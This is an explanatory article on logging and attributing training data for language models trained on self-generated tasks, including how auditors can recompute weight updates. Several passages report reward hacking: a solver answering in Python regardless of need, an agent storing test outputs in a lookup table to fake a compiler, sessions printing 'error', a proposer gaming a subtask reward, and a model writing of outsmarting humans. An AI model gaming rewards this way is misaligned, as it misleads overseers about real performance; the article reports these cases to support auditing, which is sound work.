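# Provenance logging and data attribution for self-generated training experience

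## How a model trains on experience it generates itself

Provenance logging means recording where each piece of a model's training data came from and what the training process did with it. Data attribution means estimating how much a given piece of that data contributed to a given behavior of the trained model. Both are harder when the model made the data. Several research groups now train language models on self-generated experience, meaning tasks, attempts and rewards produced wholly or in large part by the model being trained. An auditor checking how such a model came to behave as it does has to reconstruct a process in which the model wrote many of its own training tasks.

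A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a large set of numbers, its weights, determines how likely each token is. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on huge amounts of text, most of it written by people. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. People usually supply the tasks and a way to check the answers.

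In a self-training loop, the model generates much of its own training experience. A proposer (called the "challenger" in many papers) sets a task, a solver attempts it, and a judge scores the attempt. One model may play all three roles under different prompts. A rollout is the full sequence of model outputs and tool results in one attempt at a task. An episode consists of a task, one rollout, and the reward that rollout received.

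### One training step

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a single model writes small programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle consists of a Python program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$, with one part hidden. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a short description and sample inputs and outputs.

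The model begins each step by proposing puzzles. For the first two kinds, it receives a human-written prompt and a few of its own earlier puzzles, drawn at random from a store called the buffer, and writes a new program with an input. For the program-writing kind, it takes an existing program from the buffer and writes new inputs and a description. A code executor, software that runs Python, then tests the proposal. The program must run without error, return something, avoid forbidden packages, and give the same output on two separate runs. That output becomes the answer key. A puzzle that passes goes into the buffer whether or not it earns any reward, so later prompts can show it to the model again.

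Next the model attempts the puzzles as solver, and the executor checks its answers. The basic solver reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$r_{\text{solve}} = \mathbb{I}(y = y^{\star})$$

Here $y$ is the solver's answer and $y^{\star}$ the correct one. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r_{\text{solve}}$, the share of several attempts at the puzzle that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = 1 - \bar r_{\text{solve}} \quad \text{when some attempts succeed and some fail}$$

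The proposer's reward is 0 when all the solver's attempts succeed or all of them fail. If two of eight attempts succeed, the reward is 0.75, and if seven succeed, it is 0.125. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. A wrong but well-formatted response scores −0.5, and a badly formatted one scores −1.

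The training software does not use these rewards directly. It first turns each one into an advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than a baseline, such as the average of its group. The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. In Absolute Zero the baseline is the average reward $\mu$ of the responses that share the same puzzle type and role, and the software divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

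$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, a group might contain four attempts, with one right answer that scores 1 and three wrong answers in the proper format that score −0.5 each. The average is −0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.65, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right answer more likely and the text of the others less likely. If three of the four had been right, the same right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and if all four had been right, it would have had none. An auditor therefore cannot tell from an episode's reward alone how strongly it influenced the weights, because that also depends on the other attempts in the group.

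A single update then changes the weights based on the results from both roles. The team may save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at one point in training, with or without the optimizer's state (the running averages that the update rule carries over from earlier steps). The updated model generates the next puzzles.

The method worked well for its time. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on curated tasks. Despite the phrase "zero data", the pretrained model, the prompts, the executor with its checks, the reward formulas and one seed puzzle (a program that returns its input unchanged) all came from outside the loop. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role and merely prompted the model to propose, their 7-billion-parameter base model averaged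 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. This small loss suggests that the model already had much of its puzzle-writing ability before it was rewarded for proposing.

### Where the reward comes from

An executor checks an output without relying on the model's judgment. Many tasks have no such check. For these, researchers have used a self-assigned reward, which is computed from the model's own judgment or from agreement among its answers.

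Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, scored a model by the agreement among its own answers. The proposer receives a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems, and writes a question. The solver answers it several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Each attempt that matches it scores 1, and the rest score 0. The proposer scores 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 if they are unanimous or all different. The team considered letting the proposer supply the answer but decided against it because both roles share the same weights, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

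The same worry applies to the vote. If most attempts make the same mistake, those attempts earn full reward and the correct minority earns nothing. The vote was still good enough for simple material such as three-digit multiplication, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. For programming tasks, the proposer also writes five unit tests, small checks that a program must pass, and the solver's reward is the fraction it passes. Software runs those tests, but the model decided what they test, so having an executor doesn't guarantee that the standard of success came from outside the training loop. In this system, the topic prompt, the pretrained model and the scoring rules do come from outside.

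Voting doesn't help with open-ended requests, because two good answers may have almost no words in common. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a frozen copy of the starting model grade each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the response addresses the core of the question and whether the user will probably like its style. The solver's reward adds this self-assigned grade to a score from a separate reward model, which other developers had trained to rate answers. The proposer's reward rises when the reward model rates the solver's answers poorly, and also when the frozen copy grades the exchange highly.

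Kuba and colleagues added the self-grade because some runs without it went wrong. With one earlier reward model, the solver began answering most queries in Python, even when code was clearly useless. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. The outside reward model's scores caused the problem, but someone who saw only the finished model and its overuse of Python would have had little chance of discovering that.

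Later systems tie the judge more closely to the model being trained. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the initial model writes a scoring guide for each task and grades the answers against it, although the tasks are based on outside documents. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the judge during the loop, starting from an outside reward model. The same answer to the same task can then earn different rewards early and late in training, so a logged score means little without a record of which version of the judge gave it.

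Researchers disagree on how long such loops keep improving. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that unguided loops often level off or get worse. They attribute this to models reinforcing their own biases and proposing increasingly familiar tasks, and their remedy is a small set of human examples. Chu and colleagues report gains through at least ten rounds without such a set, while the systems they compared against declined after two. Each team was testing its own method, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, so neither result does much to settle the disagreement. The failure that Yu and colleagues describe is still a good reason to keep records, because a slight early bias that the loop amplifies will have started many steps before anyone notices it.

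### From puzzles to software environments

By October 2026, the approach had expanded from the narrow domains of programming puzzles and arithmetic to tasks that take many actions. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated environments, including AppWorld, a collection of imitation apps for purposes such as music, to-do lists and payments. The proposer and solver start from the same model but train separately. The proposer explores the environment, then declares a task and carries it out. It can save the environment's state when it finishes each subtask, and it also saves the final state. The solver later starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. It scores 1 if it reaches the saved final state; otherwise, its score is the fraction of saved subtask states it reached.

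Partial credit matters because when every attempt in a group fails and scores zero, every advantage is also zero, and the group contributes no learning signal from reward. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance of success per attempt and groups of 16, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups.

Their proposer's main reward is $1 - |2\hat p - 1|$, where $\hat p$ is the share of eight solver attempts that succeed. This reward is highest when half of them succeed. They add 0.3 for each distinct subtask and 0.3 for each distinct type of action. The larger of their AppWorld agents completed 25.15% of test tasks before this training and 59.67% after it. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks reached 62.65%, and this gap was wider in the other two environments. People still supplied the environments, the means of resetting them, the prompts, filters, reward weights and base model.

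One published example shows how a reward can work against an instruction. The prompt told the proposer not to declare setup steps as subtasks, but late in training the proposer logged in to a music app and declared the login as a subtask. The filter accepted it, and the reward formula gave it as much credit as any real step.

### The auditor's question

*Absolute Zero* also reports a stranger example, from a run that started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132, while reasoning about what puzzle to write next, the model planned an absurdly convoluted function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several such passages and ask others to investigate.

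This tone has at least four possible sources, and each needs different evidence. The human-written prompt already specifies a puzzle that is hard to predict and describes it as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", so a model might strike this tone without being trained to. Pretraining may have made this particular model prone to it, and running the pretrained model many times on the same prompt could help check this. The rewards may have strengthened the tendency, if earlier proposals with similar reasoning happened to receive high advantages. The wording may also have returned through the buffer. The team stripped comments from the seed programs but not from later ones, so a phrase in a comment could reappear in a later prompt and shape what the model wrote without any change to its weights.

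An auditor can still test the prompt and the untrained model. The other two explanations depend on what happened during the run, so the auditor needs provenance records to check them. These are stored records of where a task, rollout, reward or weight update came from and what the training process used it for.

Suppose the records show a suspicious episode at step 90. Whether it caused the passage at step 132 depends on what would have happened without it, which can be defined in two ways. Fixed-log replay removes the episode and leaves all later training data unchanged, while recollection removes it and lets the changed model generate its later data afresh. The two methods can give different answers because the episode influenced which puzzles the model wrote afterwards.

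The developer normally holds these records, so an outside auditor also has reason to want a tamper-evident log. Anyone who has an earlier fingerprint of such a log (a short code computed from its contents) can detect later changes or deletions. Even a full explanation of the passage would explain only a few lines of text. One boast about outsmarting humans is weak evidence of a learned goal, which is an outcome the trained model pursues across situations rather than a single habit or phrase.

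Ordinary dataset documentation cannot fill this gap, because it describes the sources, selection and known faults of a collection that existed before training began. *Absolute Zero* had no such collection, so its results table lists the amount of training data as 0. The puzzle at step 132 came from weights shaped by more than a hundred earlier updates, and those updates came from puzzles that earlier versions of the model had written. Publishing the whole buffer after the run would not fill the gap either. The buffer holds the valid puzzles but omits all attempts to solve them and every proposal that the executor rejected, even though those proposals received negative rewards and changed the weights too.

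## What to record about tasks, rollouts, rewards and weight updates

The buffer is not enough, so an auditor needs records from every stage of the loop. A minimum record contains the text of the tasks and attempts, the scores, and which updates used them, so the auditor can read what happened. A full record also allows someone with suitable hardware to load a saved checkpoint, repeat an update and compare the resulting weights. Most of the fields below belong in both records, but the full record adds a few that are large or easy to get wrong, such as the exact tokens and the optimizer's state.

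### Tasks

The log should keep the full text of every task, including parts that don't affect the answer, such as comments in a program. If it keeps only a cleaned-up version, nobody can check whether a phrase spread through later prompts. The log should also keep the proposer's reasoning, because the "uh-oh" passage appeared there.

Some logs keep a hash, or fingerprint, of the prompt instead of its text. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends prompt hashes for spotting duplicates without storing the same prompt many times. This works if the full text is stored elsewhere. In a self-training loop, the software assembles a new prompt for almost every proposal, so few prompts repeat, and nobody can recover the text from a hash alone.

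The record also needs the identifiers of the earlier tasks that the proposer saw, so that an auditor can investigate whether it came up with an idea or picked it up from an example. Searching the buffer for similar programs is a poor substitute, because the proposer may never have seen the closest match. The proposer's version matters because an auditor can run the same prompt on that checkpoint and on the pretrained model, and compare how often an odd feature of the task appears.

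Rejected proposals also affect training, but they are the records developers are most likely to discard because they look useless. For example, if the model keeps writing programs that import a forbidden package, the penalties make it less likely to do so, but the accepted puzzles don't show this. The log should therefore include the rejected reply, the check it failed and the reward it received.

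The log should record when each task was used as well as when it was created, because the two can differ. When too few new puzzles pass validation, Zhao and colleagues fill the solver's batch with old ones from the buffer, so a puzzle from step 20 may still train the solver at step 100. An auditor who knows only when the model wrote the puzzle will look at the wrong update. For tasks set in a software environment, the log also needs a copy of the starting state. Rewards in Explorer-Zero, for example, depend on saved states that the task description alone does not determine.

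### Rollouts

Training software computes updates from a rollout's tokens, and the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. For example, "The" may be a single token, or "T" followed by "he". If the log holds only text, encoding it again may produce a sequence that the model never sampled (*Agent Lightning v1.0*, 2026).

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how sensitive an update is to such differences. They took rollouts from a small model learning three-digit addition, split about one token in 25 into two pieces without changing the text, and computed the update with and without the splits from the same checkpoint. The splits moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of rollouts did. Ordinary re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded rollouts from four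 models, at most 5.2% of rollouts and 0.08% of tokens changed, while the smallest change whose effect on an update they tested was about 3% of tokens. Plain text is therefore fine for reading a rollout and probably close enough for roughly recomputing an update, but an exact recomputation needs the original token IDs.

Several training systems already record token IDs, mainly to make their own weight updates correct. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes software that treats token IDs as the authoritative version of a rollout and attaches them to each message when it is generated. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) saves the token IDs of both the prompt and the output, and overrides any token fields that the agent software supplies. *Polar* (2026) also keeps a loss mask, which marks the tokens that the model wrote so that updates train on those and not on the tool results between them. Without the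 mask, an auditor may mistake a sentence that a tool returned for one that training reinforced.

The full record includes the probability the model gave each token it wrote, usually stored as a logarithm. These probabilities show whether a strange phrase was already likely or was an unlikely sample that training then strengthened. They also help estimate what would have happened if the model had not trained on an episode. They should come from the software that generated the text, because the training software may assign different probabilities to what is nominally the same rollout.

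The probabilities are hard to interpret without the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, those become about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. An auditor who doesn't know the temperature could mistake a rare choice for a fairly common one.

In long tasks, a single rollout often comes from more than one version of the weights. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on episodes that can last more than five hours. People built the tasks, but the model generated the rollouts. The training software pauses unfinished rollouts while it updates the weights, then resumes them under the new weights. The first half of such a rollout may come from one checkpoint and the second half from the next, so the record needs a weights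 version for each stretch of tokens. Copies of the model work together in groups of up to nine, and the record also needs an identifier for each copy, because copies with identical weights see different messages. The model sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, and Zarov and colleagues also store which experts handled each token so that they can recompute the results exactly.

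Tool calls and their results can change how an auditor interprets a high score. Zarov and colleagues extracted every tool result, every error and the reason each session ended. For the three best sessions in each environment, they rebuilt the submitted work from the edit log. In a task to write a C compiler, one agent had run an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a lookup table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289, so someone with only the scores would have taken it for the best compiler in the run.

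The environment can also change during training. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, many of them to close loopholes of this kind. After a fix, the same task name may refer to different files or scoring, so each rollout's record should include the version of the environment it ran in.

### Rewards

Each component of a reward needs its own field, because the total can hide which behaviors are being rewarded. Verma trained a search agent on a weighted sum of correctness, use of sources, low cost and avoidance of repeated searches. The reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the agent was earning reward from the easier components. This is one practitioner's experience on a small budget, but the problem can arise wherever software adds scores together. In *Language Self-Play*,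 for example, the total alone would not show whether an answer's reward came mostly from the self-assigned grade or from the outside reward model.

The record should include the judge's version and prompt. If the judge is a model, an auditor can use them to rerun it on the same answer or an edited one and find out what affects the reward. If the reward comes from a majority vote, as in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the record must include every answer in the group so that the vote can be checked.

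Developers often forget to record the exact text that the judge received. Verma found that in verl, an open-source training library, the reward function often gets only the response text and the reference answer, so Verma's scoring code had to extract the tool calls and the final answer from that text. If the extraction code has a bug, a correct answer may score as wrong, and the model learns from the error. Verma therefore logs the version of the extraction code and flags for failed or cut-off responses. Keeping the full response also lets developers rescore old rollouts after fixing the code.

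A log that gives only the judge's name and score doesn't show whether the judge saw the model's private reasoning. This matters for claims about the model's goals. If the judge saw the reasoning, training may have rewarded reasoning that looked good to the judge, which makes it weaker evidence of what the model was pursuing. At Anthropic, some graders have seen reasoning that was meant to be hidden from them.

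Rewards take up little storage, so there is little reason to keep only a sample. Zarov and colleagues look for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. In a task to build a WebAssembly interpreter (a program that runs low-level code), 53 of 225 sessions scored 28.74, which is the score for a program that prints "error" whatever its input. Any one of those sessions, viewed alone, would have looked like a mediocre attempt.

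### Updates and later use

For each episode, the log should hold the identifiers of every rollout in its group, the average and spread of the group's rewards, and the resulting advantage. The software can recalculate the advantage from the rewards, but storing it takes little space and lets readers compare the two values to catch mistakes.

The log should also record which rollouts the software discarded and why. Some systems discard a whole group when every attempt earns the same reward. A rollout that never entered an update cannot have changed the weights directly, but its task may still have influenced later training, because the proposer can be shown that task as an example. Without a record of the group, that influence would be left unexplained.

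Recomputing an update also requires the batch order, the learning rate and the optimizer's state. AdamW, the update rule that Zhao and colleagues use, keeps running averages of earlier gradients (the directions in which each weight should change). Dong and Qin point out that the first AdamW step after a reset moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Later steps depend on the running averages, so the same batch can change the same weights differently after different earlier batches. A checkpoint without the optimizer's state is therefore not enough to repeat the step.

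The record should also include the code version. A commit identifies a saved version of the code, but developers often start a run with edits they haven't committed. The replay checklist in *FSPO* (2026) therefore includes the commit, a "dirty flag" that marks whether there were such edits, and a fingerprint of the configuration. The flag shows only that uncommitted edits exist, so an auditor also needs the edits themselves to reconstruct the code.

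People also intervene during training by fixing an environment, changing a setting, restarting from an earlier checkpoint or adding new tasks. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that developers' tracking tools often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. They propose logging approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a rule) in the same timeline as the technical events. These records matter more than usual in a self-training loop. If the model's tasks suddenly change character at step 60, an engineer's edit at step 59 is a much simpler explanation than a new tendency in the model, but nobody can check it without a log of interventions.

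An episode can remain in use long after its first update. The task may appear in later prompts or refill a later batch, and the rollout may end up in a dataset for another model, as has happened at OpenAI. Each new dataset should list the identifiers of the rollouts it includes. Otherwise, an auditor of the second model will find the training example but can't tell that another model wrote it while training on a particular reward.

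### A record for one puzzle

The following example uses an Absolute Zero-style loop, with invented entries. At step 90, the model proposes a puzzle in which the solver must predict what this program returns for the input `[5, 3, 8, 2]`:

```python
def f(xs):
    # hard to guess
    total = 0
    for i, x in enumerate(xs):
        total += x if i % 2 == 0 else -x
    return total
```

The program adds and subtracts the numbers in turn, so the answer is 5 − 3 + 8 − 2 = 8. The table shows the record for the puzzle and for one successful attempt. The last column shows whether each field belongs in the minimum record or only in the full one.

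| Field | Entry | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | t90-17: program, input and answer in full | Minimum |
| Proposer's prompt | Full text, template version 3 | Minimum |
| Earlier puzzles shown | t12-03, t47-51, t88-20 | Minimum |
| Proposer's weights | Checkpoint 89 | Minimum |
| Proposer's reply | Reasoning and puzzle, full text | Minimum |
| Proposer's tokens | Token IDs, probabilities and sampling settings | Full |
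| Validation | No error, no forbidden package, both test runs returned 8 | Minimum |
| Executor | Python version and fingerprint of its software image | Full |
| Proposal's reward | 6 of 8 attempts succeeded (IDs kept): 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | Minimum |
| Proposal's advantage | Group average 0.05, standard deviation 0.40: +0.50 | Minimum |
| Rollout | r90-311, solver: prompt and reply in full | Minimum |
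| Solver's weights | Checkpoint 89 for every token | Minimum |
| Tokens | 212 token IDs in the reply, with loss mask | Full |
| Token probabilities | One logarithm per reply token | Full |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, random seed 4417 | Full |
| Tools and environment | None for this puzzle | Minimum |
| How the rollout ended | Model finished its answer, no cut-off | Minimum |
| Text the judge saw | "8", extracted from the reply | Minimum |
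| Judge | Executor's equality check, version 5 | Minimum |
| Reward components | Correctness 1, format penalty 0, total 1 | Minimum |
| Group | 64 solver attempts at output puzzles (IDs kept): 40 right, 24 wrong | Minimum |
| Rollout's advantage | Average 0.4375, standard deviation 0.726: +0.77 | Minimum |
| Selection | New puzzle, kept for update 90 | Minimum |
| Batch order | Position 143 of 384 | Full |
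| Update rule | AdamW, learning rate 0.000001 | Minimum |
| Saved state | Weights before and after update 90, optimizer's state before it | Full |
| Code | Commit, plus any uncommitted edits | Minimum |
| Human interventions | None at step 90; time limit changed at step 60, with name and reason | Minimum |
| Later use | Shown to the proposer at steps 97 and 131; refilled a batch at step 104 | Minimum |

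Suppose an auditor wants to know where the comment "hard to guess" came from. The record lists three earlier puzzles, and one of them, t47-51, contains the same comment. That suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because the human-written prompt also asks for difficult puzzles. With checkpoint 89 and the stored prompt, the auditor can delete the comment from t47-51, generate many new proposals, and count how often the phrase still appears. If it appears about as often as before, copying is a less likely explanation, and the auditor would then check the rewards of earlier proposals that used the phrase.

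### Linking the records into a graph

The identifiers in the table link the records into a graph that runs from any checkpoint back to the start of training. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards consortium W3C, provides a standard vocabulary for such graphs. It describes provenance in terms of entities (things), activities (processes that use or produce things) and agents (whoever or whatever is responsible for them).

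In PROV terms, the entities in a self-training loop are checkpoints, prompts, tasks, rollouts and rewards, and the activities are proposing, validating, solving, judging and updating. A PROV entity has some fixed aspects, so a thing that changes is recorded as several entities. For example, the weights after update 89 and after update 90 need separate entries, and so does the buffer at each step. Agents include engineers, their organization and the software. An agent can also be an entity, so a checkpoint can be recorded as both a product of training and the proposer of later tasks.

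In PROV's terms, the links behind the example look like this, with the later steps first:

```
checkpoint 90      wasGeneratedBy   update 90
update 90          used             checkpoint 89, rollout r90-311, its reward
rollout r90-311    wasGeneratedBy   solving attempt
solving attempt    used             checkpoint 89, puzzle t90-17
puzzle t90-17      wasGeneratedBy   proposal
proposal           used             checkpoint 89, prompt,
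                                    puzzles t12-03, t47-51, t88-20
...
first puzzle       wasGeneratedBy   first seeding proposal
seeding proposal   used             pretrained model, prompt, seed puzzle
```

The last two lines reflect how Zhao and colleagues start the loop. Before any training, the pretrained model writes an initial stock of puzzles. Its prompt includes the one human-supplied puzzle when the stock is empty, and examples of its own puzzles after that.

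This graph has two kinds of path. One follows the text from a puzzle to the examples in its prompt, then to the examples used to generate those. With three examples per prompt, a puzzle has three parents and at most nine grandparents, few enough for a person to read. The other path follows the weights. Each update starts from the previous checkpoint, so everything used in an earlier update is an ancestor of everything the model writes later. At Absolute Zero's 384 responses per step, the puzzle at step 132 has about 50,000 earlier responses as ancestors through the weights alone.

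Being an ancestor in the graph is therefore weak evidence of influence. In PROV, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. PROV has a separate relation, `wasDerivedFrom`, for real influence, but doesn't specify how to establish it. For training logs, a sensible rule is to have the software write `used` links automatically and to add `wasDerivedFrom` only when someone has tested the influence, with a note of the method. The graph narrows down which episodes to test with attribution methods.

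Existing PROV tools for machine learning only partly suit self-training loops. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a library that exports PROV files for a training run, covering its files, settings and measurements. The library organizes training by epochs, or passes through a dataset, whereas a self-training loop needs an entry for every task and rollout. PROV-ML, an older scheme the paper discusses, divides the work into data curation, data preparation and learning. That division doesn't fit a self-training loop, where the model creates the data during the learning phase. Developers could still use PROV's relations, but they would have to record more detail. The paper lists the volume of provenance data and the work of integrating the tools among the reasons people rarely collect it.

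### What a current training tool writes by default

The logs from Tinker, a training service from the company Thinking Machines, show what ordinary logging covers. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs* lists the files that each reinforcement learning run writes. They include the run's settings, measurements for every training iteration, a list of checkpoints, a summary of each rollout and more detailed transcripts. Some gaps in these logs are expected because Tinker serves all kinds of reinforcement learning, most of which doesn't involve self-set tasks.

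| Stage | Documented default | Not among the documented defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt text in detailed transcripts | Links to earlier tasks, proposer's version, rejected proposals |
| Rollout | Lengths, step-by-step data and a sampling step number for every rollout kept; full text for 4 groups | Token IDs, per-token probabilities, environment state |
| Reward | Total and per-step rewards for every rollout kept; grading details for 4 groups | Judge's version, exact text the judge saw |
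| Update | Group numbers, learning rate, settings, checkpoint locations, code edits at the start | Advantages, batch order, code edits during the run, human interventions |
| Later use | None | Reuse in later prompts, datasets or models |

Developers can add their own measurements and log entries, so these are gaps in the defaults and not limits of the service.

The most damaging default is the limit on transcripts, which keeps the full text of prompts, responses and grading for only four groups per iteration unless the developer raises the number. If an iteration has 64 groups, the logs keep scores and lengths for the other 60 but no text. By contrast, verl's tracing feature covers every sample unless the developer sets a limit, according to the library's *Trace Function Usage Instructions*.

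Verma recommends sampling training logs that grow too large, which is reasonable when the goal is to check that training works. Sampling does much more harm to a provenance graph. If the software keeps a random tenth of the tasks, the chance that a given puzzle, one of its parents and one of that parent's parents are all kept is one in a thousand. A developer who needs to save storage would do better to keep all the text and drop the token probabilities, which would leave the minimum record intact.

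The files contain even less about groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. Tinker drops these groups before training and reports only their token counts and cost, and an earlier version of the documentation did not list even those. In a self-training loop, such a group means that the model set a task it always solves or always fails. A long series of them could show that the proposer is drifting toward trivial or impossible tasks well before the average scores do. Raising the transcript limit to cover every group would fill the largest gap in the files and requires changing only one setting, but the developer would have to write extra code to save the dropped groups and the links between tasks.

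## Recomputing the weight updates from the records

An auditor with a full record can test whether the logged experience produced the model by loading a saved checkpoint, applying the logged rollouts and advantages in their original order, and comparing the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the weights match, that is strong evidence that the log contains everything that changed them between the two checkpoints. If they don't match, either the log is wrong or incomplete, or the auditor's computer rounded its arithmetic differently from the developer's, and much of the difficulty is in telling which.

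### Repeating one update

To check update 90 in the earlier example, the auditor loads checkpoint 89 with the optimizer's state and feeds the 384 logged responses to the training software as token IDs. For each token the model wrote, the update uses two probabilities: the one under the weights now being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and the one under the weights that generated the rollout, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Many systems put these into a clipped loss:

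$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}, \qquad L = -\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-c,\ 1+c)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, and $c$, often 0.2, limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. With $c = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability is more than 20% higher than when the model generated it. The software combines the losses across the batch and computes the gradient, which AdamW uses to adjust the weights.

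The auditor saves a lot of time by not having to generate any text. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports a standard training run in which each step took 1,225 seconds on average, including 591 for generation and 499 for the weight update. On those figures, recomputing only the update would take about 41% of the original time.

The auditor also needs to know how the software divided each batch. In some runs in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong et al., 2026), the software split each batch of 64 into four smaller ones and updated the weights after each. Some systems recalculate $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with the training software, while others reuse the probabilities that the generation software reported. In the latter, those probabilities are an input to the update, so nobody can repeat the update exactly from the minimum record.

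Comparing the two sets of weights directly can be misleading. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and develops training software, found that about 99% of weights in the 16-bit format bf16 are identical before and after a reinforcement learning update. A checkpoint with no training at all would therefore appear to be 99% correct. It is better to compare the changes in the weights, $\Delta$:

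$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{recomputed}} - \Delta_{\text{recorded}} \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{recorded}} \rVert}$$

A perfect match scores 0, and a recomputation that leaves the weights unchanged scores 1. The saved weights must also be precise enough to show the change. Near 0.01, bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of 0.000001 usually disappears in rounding. The auditor therefore needs the more precise copy of the weights that training software often keeps for this reason.

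### Checking that the model wrote the rollouts

A matching update shows that the logged text and advantages lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't show that the model being trained wrote the text. If a developer mixed in answers from another model and labeled them as the trained model's own, the update would still match. A match also doesn't show whether records are missing for things that never changed the weights directly, such as tasks whose attempts the software discarded.

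The test that takes the least compute to check whether a logged checkpoint generated the logged text is to run the checkpoint over the tokens and compare its probabilities with those in the log. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, called rescoring, to check its own system. Rescoring is faster than generation because the model can process a whole rollout at once instead of one token at a time. Text from a different model would tend to include tokens to which this checkpoint assigns low probability, but text from a neighboring checkpoint would be hard to distinguish from this checkpoint's own.

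If the log includes a random seed for each rollout, the auditor can run a stricter test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampling method for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. It uses the seed to compute a random-looking number for each possible token, adds that number to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor can recompute the totals and check that each logged token had the highest one. Rounding may change the result when two tokens nearly tie, so a few mismatches are not suspicious.

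Regenerating the rollouts is much harder, because one different token changes the context for every later token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports giving a 235-billion-parameter model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software always choosing the most likely token. The model produced 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". In a self-training loop, a small difference like this can change a reward, then the next update, then the puzzles the model writes afterwards. Recomputing from logged tokens avoids this, because the auditor starts each check from a saved checkpoint and uses the original text instead of having the model write new text.

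Rewards and tool results that come from an environment need a separate check. In *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss saved only the starting settings and actions of game-playing agents, then ran the games again to recover everything else. The reruns took 0.7% to 22% of the training time. Ten of the eleven environments repeated exactly, but in the other, a simulated walking robot, rounding errors changed 5 of 100 repeats. The method works only when the environment behaves the same way each time, so if a model's tools include a live website, the auditor has to rely on the logged results.

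### Why two runs give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Language models add up long lists of numbers for every token, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits those sums among many cores.

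Thinking Machines Lab argues that answers vary during generation because the server processes requests in batches of different sizes, not because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. The programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, called kernels, normally add in the same order when given the same batch. However, how they split the sums depends partly on the batch size, which changes with how busy the server is. A batch-invariant kernel fixes this by adding each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

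The software finds the gradient for a weight update by working backwards through the model. A widely used kernel for one part of this calculation does let cores add to a running total in whatever order they finish, so the same batch can give slightly different gradients on the same machine. Kernels with a fixed order exist, but the developer has to use them during the original run. If an auditor switches to them later, the results will be repeatable but may still differ from the developer's.

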